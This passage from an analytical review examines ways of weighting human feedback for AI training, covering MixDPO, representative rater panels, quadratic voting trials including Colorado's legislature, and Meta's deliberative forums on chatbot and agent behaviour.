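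Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to infer how strong people's preferences are without asking them. DPO uses a fixed number, β, to turn differences in score into choices. MixDPO assumes that β varies between judgments and estimates its distribution from ordinary comparisons. On the real ratings in PRISM, this raised the win rate of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against the same model before preference training from 51.1% to 62.3%, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the same version of MixDPO lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, although a version with a different distribution raised it slightly.

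MixDPO can't single out people who care a lot, because it uses the same distribution for every comparison. Imai and colleagues also assume that raters share one idea of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it. The gains on PRISM may come from making training less sensitive to contradictory judgments, so they don't show that the method gave more weight to people with stronger preferences.

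### Choosing raters who match the public

Sana and colleagues tried to represent each part of the public in proportion to its size, without considering competence or intensity. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 real PRISM raters, with quotas to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

Their "hard panel" was chosen by lottery, like a jury. It had 145 raters, the most that could together meet the quotas, and only their 5,737 comparisons counted. Of the lotteries that produce such a panel, the researchers used the one that gives the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance. Their "soft panel" keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of being selected. Representing the public equally can therefore require very unequal weights for raters. If someone from a group that is rare in the pool has a 50%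 chance of selection and someone from a common group has a 5% chance, the first person gets ten times the weight.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on each panel and on the full pool. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed a constitution that members of the American public had helped to write. The hard-panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time, and the soft-panel model beat it 52.0% of the time. The soft-panel model's lead is small but probably real, since its margin of error (50.6% to 53.4%) stays above 50%.

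The difference between the two panels is surprising, because on average they have the same training objective. If better representation explained the whole gain, the soft panel should do about as well as a typical hard panel. The researchers drew only one panel for their main experiment, so they may have been lucky.

Repetition may also have affected the results. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard-panel model went through each of its comparisons about 20 times and the soft-panel model about twice. A model trained on a separate set of 230 raters chosen to represent Americans went through each comparison about 12 times and ranked second. To test this, Sana and colleagues retrained the models with fewer steps, so that all of them changed by similar amounts. The models ranked in the same order and the gaps between them shrank slightly, which makes repetition a less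 likely explanation but doesn't rule out chance.

Even the soft panel's gain may not come from the quotas. Both panels first average each rater's comparisons, while the full-pool model counts every comparison equally. The soft panel's 52.0% therefore combines the effects of the quotas and the averaging.

Also, only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. A British person can fill an American quota for marital status or education without sharing typical American views on guns or free speech. Yet the model trained on the hard panel's feedback won 57.6% of the time against the model trained on feedback from 230 raters chosen to represent Americans. This makes it less likely that the hard panel's model won because the panel's values were closer to the American public's.

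### The choice of yardstick

Most of these studies measure success by a standard that suits their own weights.

| Study | Raters | Basis of the weights | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Real | Agreement among reliable raters | AI judges' overall preference |
| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Real and simulated | Estimated expertise | Known correct answers |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated | Trust, which can be negative | The simulated task's true goal |
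| Whitfill and Slocum | Real | Stated payment | The raters' choices and payments, and Arena-Hard |
| Sana and colleagues | Real | Match with American adults | An AI judge applying an American constitution |

The standard used to test models can decide which weighting method scores higher. The five people in the earlier example favor A by three votes to two, but favor B by six to three when strength counts. A developer who counts people equally trains a model that gives A, and one who counts strength trains a model that gives B. If the test counts each person's judgment once, the first model scores 60% and the second 40%. If it weights judgments by strength, the first scores 33% and the second 67%. Both developers can therefore report that their weights worked if each tests with the same weights used in training.

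Automated judges don't solve this problem. They compare two answers and pick one as better, so a model gets no credit for an answer that a minority needs but the judge ranks lower. A method that removes disagreement from the training data may look better on such a test because the test also leaves out disagreement.

The correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on whose votes the developer counted. Ghiasvand and colleagues therefore have the most convincing standard for judging their results, though those results apply only to questions with known answers. Hosseini and colleagues also have an independent standard, but only because they programmed the goal themselves and decided which raters would share it.

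When raters' values differ, developers can report results for each group separately. Imai and colleagues did this for ordinary DPO and found that the model often favored the chosen answers less strongly in groups with fewer raters than it did on average overall. In the short-story example, a model that always preferred blunt feedback would agree with 68% of all the judgments. Separate scores would show that it agreed with seven of the raters 95% of the time and with the other three 5% of the time.

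## Trials of quadratic voting

Whitfill and Slocum's raters named prices that they never had to pay, so they could have called every improvement valuable. Under quadratic voting, casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits from a fixed budget, so exaggerating about one issue leaves fewer credits for the others. Researchers have tried quadratic voting in opinion surveys, in simulated elections and in votes on how AI models should behave. Legislators in Colorado have used it to decide which bills to fund.

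### Surveys of political opinion

Survey researchers usually measure strength of opinion with a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". Respondents can give as many strong answers as they like, so some people give one to almost every question.

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared quadratic voting with a seven-point Likert scale. About 3,200 registered American voters gave their views on ten proposals, such as banning abortion and raising the minimum wage. A third used the Likert scale. Another third watched a 90-second video about quadratic voting and then had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the proposals. The rest did both, starting with the Likert scale.

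A budget of credits forces people to set priorities. One person who took both the Likert survey and the credit survey gave strong answers on every Likert proposal except sending troops to fight ISIS, but spent credits only on the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay for women. Among everyone who took both surveys, 13% gave strong answers to at least eight of the ten proposals on the Likert scale, compared with 7% when using credits, if three or more votes count as a strong answer.

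Answers bunched around the middle under quadratic voting. The budget would push them there whatever people believed, because 100 credits buy only about three votes on each of ten proposals. The bunching is therefore weak evidence for Quarfoot and colleagues' suggestion that the country may be less divided than ordinary surveys imply. People also revised their votes on 35% of the proposals, compared with 8% on the Likert scale. The researchers take this as a sign of more careful thought, but they counted a revision whenever someone paused for two seconds between votes on the same proposal, and most of the revisions added votes.

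Fewer people than expected abstained on a proposal. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some bought a single vote just to use up leftover credits. If so, some single votes don't reflect a real opinion on the proposal.

The researchers tested whether either method predicted action by asking people which issues they wanted more information about in order to act on them. The two methods did equally well at separating strong views from moderate ones. With either method, people asked for information in about 42% of the cases where they strongly favored a proposal, 30% of those where they strongly opposed it and 23% of the rest. But quadratic voting also distinguished among people who strongly favored a proposal, as those who cast four or more votes for it were more likely to ask for information than those who cast three.

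Asking for information takes one click, so it is weak evidence that someone would act. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, gave people more demanding tasks. They randomly assigned 3,551 American citizens to one of three surveys about ten policies. The first used a seven-point Likert scale. The second added a question about how important each issue was to the person, from "not at all" to "extremely", and the researchers multiplied the two answers. The third gave people 100 credits for quadratic voting.

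Respondents then had a chance to win $100 and could promise some of it to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took part again and could write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also reduce a gift they had made to a stranger after learning that the stranger had supported one group that favored immigration and another that opposed gun control.

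For each survey method, the researchers calculated how much people's actions changed from one end of the scale to the other, in standard deviations. The table gives the improvement over the Likert scale alone.

| Action | Likert scale plus importance question | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Donation about gun control | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Donation about immigration | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Length of letter about abortion | 0.38 | 0.68 |
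| Length of letter about the minimum wage | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Cut in the gift, in dollars | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Cut in the gift, as a share | 0.38 | 0.98 |

On average, quadratic voting improved on the Likert scale by 0.52, and the importance question improved on it by 0.27, about half as much. The last two rows measure the same decision, but leaving out either one changes that fraction only slightly, to 46% or 58%. Quadratic voting beat the importance question by clearly more than chance would explain only for donations about gun control.

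Cavaillé and colleagues write that quadratic voting at least doubled the Likert scale's figure for all the tasks in the second round, but this is hard to reconcile with an improvement of only 0.03 for the minimum wage.

Comparing the ends of the scales also favors quadratic voting. Many people choose "strongly favor", but few cast seven votes on one issue, because that uses 49 credits. The people at the ends of the quadratic scale are therefore a more select group. If two scales predict donations equally well across the whole sample, but answers on one are spread half as widely, the difference in donations between its ends will be twice as large. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise increased along with the signal.

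Quadratic voting helped identify people with something at stake. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women on the Likert scale, but under quadratic voting, people who cast more votes for it were more likely to be women. Similarly, people who cast more votes for parental leave were more likely to have just had a child or to be planning one. A developer can't identify these people from the consistency tests described earlier.

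The method has some practical drawbacks. In Cavaillé and colleagues' study, 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the other surveys. Quarfoot and colleagues found similar completion rates for both methods, but people rated the quadratic survey slightly lower (7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5), and some complained that they couldn't express how they really felt.

Neither study tested whether the quadratic rule is necessary. The benefit may come mostly from showing people all the issues together and making them choose. If so, a developer could get much of it by asking raters to divide 100 points among the issues, which is easier to explain. But when each point counts as one vote, people have a reason to put everything on one issue if the result will affect them, so the quadratic rule may matter more in a real vote than in a survey.

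### Four California ballot measures

A good measure of how strongly people feel doesn't guarantee better decisions. Casella and Sanchez (2019) studied decisions directly in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*. In May 2016, they asked 647 Californians about four proposals that might appear on the state ballot. These concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. People said how they would vote on each proposal and divided 100 points among the four to show how much each mattered to them.

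Half of them then used a simplified form of quadratic voting. They could vote on all four measures with a weight of 1 each, on three with a weight of 1.2, on two with a weight of 1.5, or on one with a weight of 2. These weights roughly match quadratic voting with a budget of four credits, in which someone who puts all four on one measure gets √4 = 2 votes, and someone who splits them evenly between two gets √2, or about 1.4, on each. About 40% of people voted on only one measure.

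The other half used storable votes, a simpler system that gives everyone one ordinary vote on each measure and a single bonus vote to add to any measure they choose.

In the real samples, the new systems produced the same four results as majority rule. The result on the immigration measure came closest to changing. The measure failed by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

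To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections for each system. They built each electorate by drawing people at random from the original sample, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. In some simulations people voted as they had in the survey, while in others they followed their own priorities half the time and voted at random the other half.

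The researchers measured welfare by adding up the points that people on the winning side gave each measure. On their scale, 0% is the welfare expected from deciding by coin flip and 100% is the most any set of results could achieve. The table gives averages over the different ways of voting.

| Result | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare under majority rule, same sample | 72% | 95% |
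| Welfare under the new system | 86% | 98% |
| Elections in which a minority won at least one measure | 35% | 30% |
| Share of those elections in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% |

Quadratic voting raised average welfare from 95% to 98%. Compared with majority rule, it produced better results in roughly 21% of the elections, worse results in 9% and the same results in the remaining 70%. The gains in average welfare were not statistically significant for either system.

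Casella and Sanchez report in their abstract that quadratic voting causes more inefficient minority victories than storable votes do, meaning cases in which the smaller side wins although the larger side cares more in total. This result depends on a chance difference between the samples. In the group that used quadratic voting, the majority on immigration also happened to care more in total, so a new system had little to correct and more chance of making things worse. When the researchers adjusted both sets of simulations to have the same mix of views on immigration, welfare fell in 17% of the elections with a minority victory under quadratic voting and in 22% under storable votes.

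They also found that giving everyone an ordinary vote on each measure, in addition to their quadratic votes, made harmful minority victories much rarer with little effect on average welfare. A developer could do something similar by counting every comparison once and using credits only for extra weight. Raters with strong feelings could still change a close result, but they would need more support to overturn a large majority.

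Like an equal credit budget, the welfare measure treats everyone as having the same total amount at stake. Each person had 100 points, so someone who hardly cared about any of the issues counted as much as someone whose parents might be deported. The simulations therefore show that quadratic voting can help people trade influence on one issue for influence on another, but not that it gives more influence to those with more at stake overall. The studies that tested a model using the same feedback weights they had trained it on have the same problem.

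Voters didn't need to be very skilled for this to work. About half the time, participants didn't spread their votes according to the rule that Casella and Sanchez had estimated from the participants' points. Average welfare still rose when simulated voters acted at random half the time. But the simulated voters couldn't make deals with each other, so the results don't address collusion.

### Votes on how AI models should behave

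Inclusive.AI is an online platform on which people discuss how an AI model should behave, first with a chatbot and then with each other, before voting on what to change. Its developers have used it to run two experiments comparing quadratic voting with weighted voting, in which people divide their tokens among the options and each token counts as one vote. (The papers sometimes call weighted voting "ranked voting".) In half of the groups, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the other half, 20% of the people had 80% of the tokens, to imitate a system in which early adopters have most of the power.

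The 80/20 split gives each favored person 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. That means 16 times as many votes under weighted voting, but only about four times as many under quadratic voting, where votes grow with the square root of the tokens. Quadratic voting should therefore limit the effect of unequal budgets, but not remove it.

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, asked 114 Americans how a model should describe political videos. Participants saw GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it, and voted on four options. The table gives the average share of tokens participants put on each.

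| Option | Quadratic, equal | Quadratic, 20/80 | Weighted, equal | Weighted, 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide more specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Analyze speakers' emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| Add a way for users to give feedback | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |

All four groups ranked the options in the same order. Sharma and colleagues write in their abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but the significant effects of voting method they report are on people's opinions of the process. For example, people who used quadratic voting were less worried that the vote would lead to unexpected results, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

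The other experiment, reported in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026), was about stereotypes in images. Its participants were 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria, and 75 blind people in the United States. When asked for "a nurse helping a CEO", the image generator DALL·E could draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. Participants could vote to leave the model alone, have it use more information about the user, have it learn each user's preferences, or let users add tags to their requests.

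In the first set of participants, learning users' preferences got the largest average share of tokens under all four voting systems, between 30% and 34%. The voting method made more difference to lower-ranked options, such as using more information about the user, which got 27% of tokens under weighted voting and 15% under quadratic voting. The overall effect of voting method was statistically significant in a simple test (p = 0.02), but not in one that also accounted for the distribution of tokens and its interaction with voting method (p = 0.11).

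Among the blind participants, voting method had no significant effect. Tags got the largest share in three groups, and learning users' preferences did in the group with weighted voting and unequal tokens. Each of these groups had only 18 to 20 people, so one group could easily differ by chance.

Comparing shares of tokens can also be misleading. Suppose someone puts 64 tokens on one option and 36 on another. Weighted voting counts this as 64% to 36%, while quadratic voting counts it as eight votes to six, or 57% to 43%. To express the same priorities under both systems, a person therefore has to divide the tokens differently. The average shares also count each participant equally, so they may not match the final tally in the groups with unequal tokens.

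Participants generally liked the process. In the image experiment, they gave it an average of 6.2 out of 7 for being enjoyable or meaningful, and 5.8 for whether they would trust it to reflect public consensus. Those who used quadratic voting rated it 0.39 points higher for fairness than those who used weighted voting, but about 0.2 points lower for both participatory democracy and civil liberties. The researchers asked about so many aspects of democracy that a few differences of this size could arise by chance.

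Equal token budgets seem to have mattered to participants at least as much as the formula for counting votes. In the image experiment, people with equal tokens were less worried about unexpected outcomes, by nearly a point. In the video experiment, equal tokens raised ratings of political equality by 0.8 points.

These ratings don't measure whether the groups made good decisions. People can enjoy a vote and consider it fair even if the option they choose makes the model worse. A better test would build a version of the model for each option and have other users compare the versions without knowing which option had won. Some participants were also skeptical that developers would act on the result.

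Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalized people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. Their image experiment can't support this, because none of the groups used one person, one vote. The researchers also analyzed the blind participants and those from poorer countries separately, so there was no contest between a marginalized minority and a larger majority, which is where quadratic voting would be expected to help.

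### Colorado's spending bills

Colorado's legislators have used quadratic voting for decisions about state spending. Every year, they set aside a small part of the state budget for new bills, and far more bills compete for it than the state can afford. In 2018, Democrats in the House of Representatives gave each member 15 votes to cast for 15 bills. Chris Hansen, the representative who organized the vote, told The Colorado Sun that this produced a "big blob" of bills with about the same number of votes.

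By April 2019, more than 100 bills costing over $120 million were competing for $40 million. Hansen met Glen Weyl, who had developed the theory of quadratic voting, and House Democrats tried the method that spring. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023), each Democratic lawmaker gets 100 credits. That is enough for one vote on each of 100 bills or ten votes on a single bill.

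A bill to reduce the pay gap between men and women came first, and health care bills took five of the top ten places. Hansen said the poll gave "a better signal with less noise". RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl helped start and that worked on the poll, also reports that the poll gave a clear order of priorities. But Democrats in the state Senate ranked their favorite bills that year, and Rachel Zenzinger, who chaired the Senate's appropriations committee, thought this was more straightforward and led to a similar result. The two chambers have different members, so comparing their results can't show how much the method mattered.

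The poll was only advisory, and party leaders funded some bills that had ranked low, including one to overhaul sales tax collection. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, also got relatively few votes. Hansen said this was because lawmakers expected them to go ahead anyway and didn't want to waste credits on them.

This is sensible, since the value of an extra vote depends on the chance that it changes the result. But it means that few votes don't always show a lack of interest. Raters could reason the same way. If they all expect others to vote against dangerous medical advice, they may save their credits for questions of style, and the model could then learn too little about the danger.

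Others in the state government began to use the method too. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes a behavioral health task force that used quadratic voting on 19 proposals. One of them, to create a new state agency, won strong support, and the governor endorsed it. In other cases, the governor's office didn't adopt the results, which disappointed some participants. In 2021, Democrats in both chambers used quadratic voting to set priorities among more than 80 bills, with $50 million to spend. Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022.

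The polls ran into legal trouble because they were anonymous. Hansen thought privacy would help members vote for what they really wanted, without pressure from colleagues. RadicalxChange added up the votes and deleted the individual ballots. In 2022, the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition told lawmakers that this broke the state's open meetings law, according to HPPR's *Colorado Democrats defend use of secret ballots at the Capitol* (2023). Lawmakers held another anonymous poll the following spring. That July, a conservative nonprofit, the Public Trust Institute, and a Colorado resident sued them.

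The lawmakers argued that they weren't taking any formal action, because each bill still had to go through public hearings and votes. But Judge David Goldberg ruled in the Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) that setting priorities is part of making policy and that the polls were unlawful secret ballots. He called quadratic voting itself "a useful tool" and said that lawmakers could continue to use it if they made their votes public.

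That April, Democrats decided to make the results of their bill survey public, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey* (2024). They may have given up quadratic voting at the same time, since Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on* described the new process as a replacement for it. KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024) reported that in the first open survey, five bills tied for first place among the Senate Democrats' more expensive proposals. Like the "big blob" of 2018, a five-way tie gives leaders little help in choosing between those bills.

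Publishing legislators' votes lets citizens hold their representatives to account. Most raters don't represent anyone, so this reason for publishing applies to them only if a developer treats them as a kind of legislature. Publishing votes makes collusion easier, because people who agree to support each other's priorities can check that everyone kept the deal. Goldberg noted that the ballots could reveal trading relationships between lawmakers, which he considered a reason to publish them. A developer could keep raters' votes secret from each other but let an independent auditor inspect them.

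### Giving raters a budget

Everyone in these trials could see the whole list of issues before spending any credits. The list had four to ten items in the surveys and experiments, and around a hundred in Colorado. But raters usually see prompts one at a time and don't know what will come next, so a rater who spends 49 credits on a rude joke in the third prompt may not have enough left for a dangerous drug dose in the eightieth.

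A developer could give raters ten comparisons at a time and let them revise their votes before submitting. This would be much more work than answering a survey. Respondents in Quarfoot and colleagues' study took about 13 seconds per proposal, but each proposal was a single sentence. A rater would have to read 20 complete answers and remember them well enough to decide which differences mattered most.

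The number of votes a rater casts on a comparison would also depend on the other comparisons in the batch. Suppose a rater cares about medical errors with a strength of 3 and about differences in style with a strength of 1, and uses 100 credits to cast votes in proportion to those strengths, as in the formula given earlier.

| Batch | Votes per medical error | Votes per difference in style |
|---|---|---|
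| One medical error and nine differences in style | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Ten medical errors | 3.2 | none in batch |
| Ten differences in style | none in batch | 3.2 |

The same medical error gets more than twice as many votes in a batch of trivial comparisons as in a batch of other medical errors. If the developer used votes as weights, a difference in style in the last batch would count as much as a medical error in the second. Cavaillé and colleagues raise this problem for surveys too, and say the effect of changing the list of issues still needs study.

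Putting the same reference comparison in every batch would help. If the strength of this rater's preference on the reference is 2, a medical error will always get 1.5 times as many votes as the reference, and a difference in style half as many. The developer could use these ratios as weights. But a rater could inflate all the other weights by giving the reference very few votes, so the developer would also have to rescale each rater's weights to average 1.

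Developers could also have people vote on a fixed list of priorities, such as accurate medical advice, good poetry and a polite tone. Raters would still judge individual answers with ordinary clicks, and the developer would use the votes to decide how much each type of prompt counts. This would let Whitfill and Slocum's two hypothetical users show that one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. But it wouldn't distinguish a serious medical error from a minor one.

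The simplest approach is to ask raters how important each comparison is as they make it. This doesn't need a fixed list, and in Cavaillé and colleagues' study it provided about half the benefit of quadratic voting. They suggest an importance question may be enough for less politicized issues, which would include most requests to a chatbot. The developer would still have to rescale each rater's answers so that nobody gains by calling everything extremely important.

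In theory, people spend their credits honestly because they care about the result and their votes might change it. A paid rater who makes a few hundred of the many thousands of comparisons in a dataset has little reason to think about the result or their effect on it. A budget would mainly make these raters think about priorities, as it did in the surveys.

Raters with an agenda would have a reason to create fake accounts. These help as they do when votes cost money, but here each account also comes with a free budget, so a person with four accounts could cast 40 votes on one issue instead of ten. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that fake accounts and bots could interfere with Inclusive.AI, and suggest checking identity documents or biometrics. Colorado didn't have this problem because only elected members received a ballot.

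## Deliberative polls and other tests of discussion

Quadratic voting records people's priorities at the time of the vote. Someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should remember old conversations can still spend 49 credits on the question. Deliberation weighting would favor the opinion that person holds after discussing it.

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed a way to measure such opinions in 1988. His Deliberative Poll surveys a random sample of the public, gives them information and time to talk, and then surveys them again. Meta has held several of these polls on AI since 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs.

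### How a Deliberative Poll works

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

The polling company YouGov first interviewed about 16,300 adults from its online panels. About a third were interested in joining a discussion. The organizers invited 3,974 of these people and put another 1,502 in a control group, which answered the same two surveys but got no briefing or discussion.

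Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against 38 proposals, which an advisory committee had vetted. They then talked by video in small groups, usually of 8 to 10 people according to Meta. Software ran the meetings, managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't spoken and intervening if anyone was uncivil. Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. After the weekend, participants rated the proposals again from 0 to 10.

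The control group shows how much opinion would have moved anyway:

effect = (participants' change) − (control group's change).

For example, American participants lowered their average rating of letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15 (the figures are rounded). The American control group lowered its rating by 0.37 points, so about 0.60 points of the participants' drop is due to the event.

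The sample was less random than the theory requires. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up for surveys, and only 9.4% of those YouGov interviewed took part in the forum. The control group doesn't solve this, because its members had volunteered too.

The control group was not always a good match either. In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, when chance would produce about two differences. One of these proposals would let people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, as long as they know what they are dealing with. German participants raised their rating from 3.77 to 4.31, while the controls' rating went from 4.83 to 4.76. The weekend may have changed participants' minds, or an unusually disapproving group may have drifted back towards the average.

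### What people decided about chatbots

The table gives the percentage of participants in favor of five proposals before and after the 2023 forum.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
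| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let assistants give answers that some people find offensive | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| Use the user's online activity, with permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |

Discussion made the most practical difference to the first proposal. In Spain and the United States, supporters outnumbered opponents before the weekend. Afterwards, opponents were the larger group, at 47% in Spain and 52% in the United States. A developer who followed the larger group would therefore have trained the model differently depending on whether opinion was measured before or after the discussion.

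Most opinions hardly moved. Across 36 proposals and four countries, participants' average rating changed significantly more or less than the controls' in 30 of 144 cases. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the event did have an effect, but nearly four fifths of the cases show no clear sign of one. On the last two proposals in the table, the difference was not significant in any country.

Even the count of 30 may be too high. Chang and colleagues used standard tests that treat participants as independent, but people in the same group heard the same arguments. If the changes of opinion within groups of nine had a correlation of only 0.05, the 393 American participants would provide about as much information as 281 independent ones.

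Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion that survives the counterarguments is also a considered judgment. If discussion doesn't change the average opinion, a cheap survey would have given developers the same average.

### Agents and AI glasses

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a Community Forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of just answering questions. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that another 1,033 people formed the control group.

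Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarizes participants' views on 19 proposals. Participants wanted agents to remember their behavior only if they opted in. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything and to be open about the tasks they complete. They were more willing to let an agent help with a user's relationships if the other person knew about it. After the discussions, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive.

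General attitudes to AI also became more favorable, though not everywhere. A later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |

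These figures are weak evidence about how an agent should behave, because a person can welcome AI and still want an agent to ask before it books a flight.

Two more forums followed in November 2025. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum on AI agents, which included 503 people in the United States and India. Participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to risky uses if an agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, but wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language.

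The other forum asked 319 Americans about AI glasses that can record what the wearer sees. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for recording only on the wearer's instruction rose from 73% to 86%.

Support for a proposal can rise after discussion without the proposal becoming more popular overall. When participants discussed a compromise in which the glasses decide what to capture but ask permission first, support rose from 41% to 46%, opposition rose from 29% to 33%, and the average rating barely moved (5.57 to 5.61 out of 10). The share with no opinion fell from 15% to 4%. Discussion helped these people form an opinion without favoring either side, which is useful to know if a developer suspects that raters have been answering at random.

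### Sponsors, dominant speakers and group pressure

A company that pays for a forum may influence its results. Meta's process begins with choosing a topic, and the company says it develops the educational materials with Stanford and other outside experts. Participants can rate only the proposals they are given. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, more people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after the event than before it, a result that an AI company would welcome.

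The briefing is only one possible explanation. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% over the 2023 forum, so some people may have warmed to AI by trying it. Participants also became less willing to give the sponsor a free hand in some cases, such as the secret use of past conversations. The best test would be to give randomly chosen groups a briefing written by Meta's critics and see whether they reach the same conclusions. None of the Meta forums described here did this.

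A sponsor can also affect how the public hears about the results. Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5% on some questions". That number matches one from the knowledge quiz, in which the share of Germans who knew what a chatbot's "hallucinations" are rose by 20.5 percentage points. Broxmeyer also wrote that discussion increased support for using past conversations if people know about it. In Chang and colleagues' figures, support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and only the Spanish participants moved significantly more than their control group.

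Educated people might also dominate the discussions. The software gives everyone a chance to speak, but it can't make everyone equally persuasive. Chang and colleagues found that gaps in opinion between education levels mostly stayed about the same, which suggests that less educated people didn't simply adopt the views of the others. But only about four of the 414 Spanish participants and 11 of the 393 Americans had no more than primary education, so comparisons involving them mean very little.

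Brazil had 26 participants with little schooling, about 8% of its total. YouGov's weights seem to have raised their share to 22%, to match the population, so each of them would have counted about 3.5 times as much as a participant with some university education. Weights like these correct for an unrepresentative sample, but they can't add missing people to the conversations. If a group of nine includes no one with little schooling, its members won't hear such a person's arguments, however heavily the analysts later weight someone in another group.

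There is better evidence from older Deliberative Polls. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue, from 21 polls. They found no routine or strong tendency for groups to move towards the views of their socially advantaged members. (Fishkin is one of the authors.)

They also found no general tendency towards group polarization, in which like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie demonstrated this effect in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), in which residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Deliberative Polls mix people with different views and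 give them arguments from both sides, which probably explains the different result. A developer who let raters discuss answers only with colleagues from the same office could easily cause the same polarization.

### How long the new opinions last

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab hopes the forums can provide "durable steers" for AI companies. But the 2023 forum surveyed participants only twice, once before the event and once after, so its results can't show whether their opinions lasted a year.

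For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed up with participants in America in One Room, a national deliberative poll. About a year after the event, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. This doesn't settle whether opinions on policy last, because someone can stay interested in politics and still return to an old opinion about taxes.

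Opinion outside the forums is also moving quickly. Before any discussion, 50% of the American sample in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38% in 2025. The samples were different, but the fall is larger than the rise that either American forum produced. A developer who trained on the considered opinions of 2023 might need to collect new ones fairly soon.

### Raters who discuss disputed labels

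Smaller experiments have tested discussion on the kind of work that raters do. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) built Cicero, a system that has online workers who disagree about an answer debate it in a live chat. On a task that involved identifying the relationships a sentence expresses, the average worker's accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points. An earlier system, in which workers saw each other's general justifications but couldn't have a conversation, raised it by 6.8 points.

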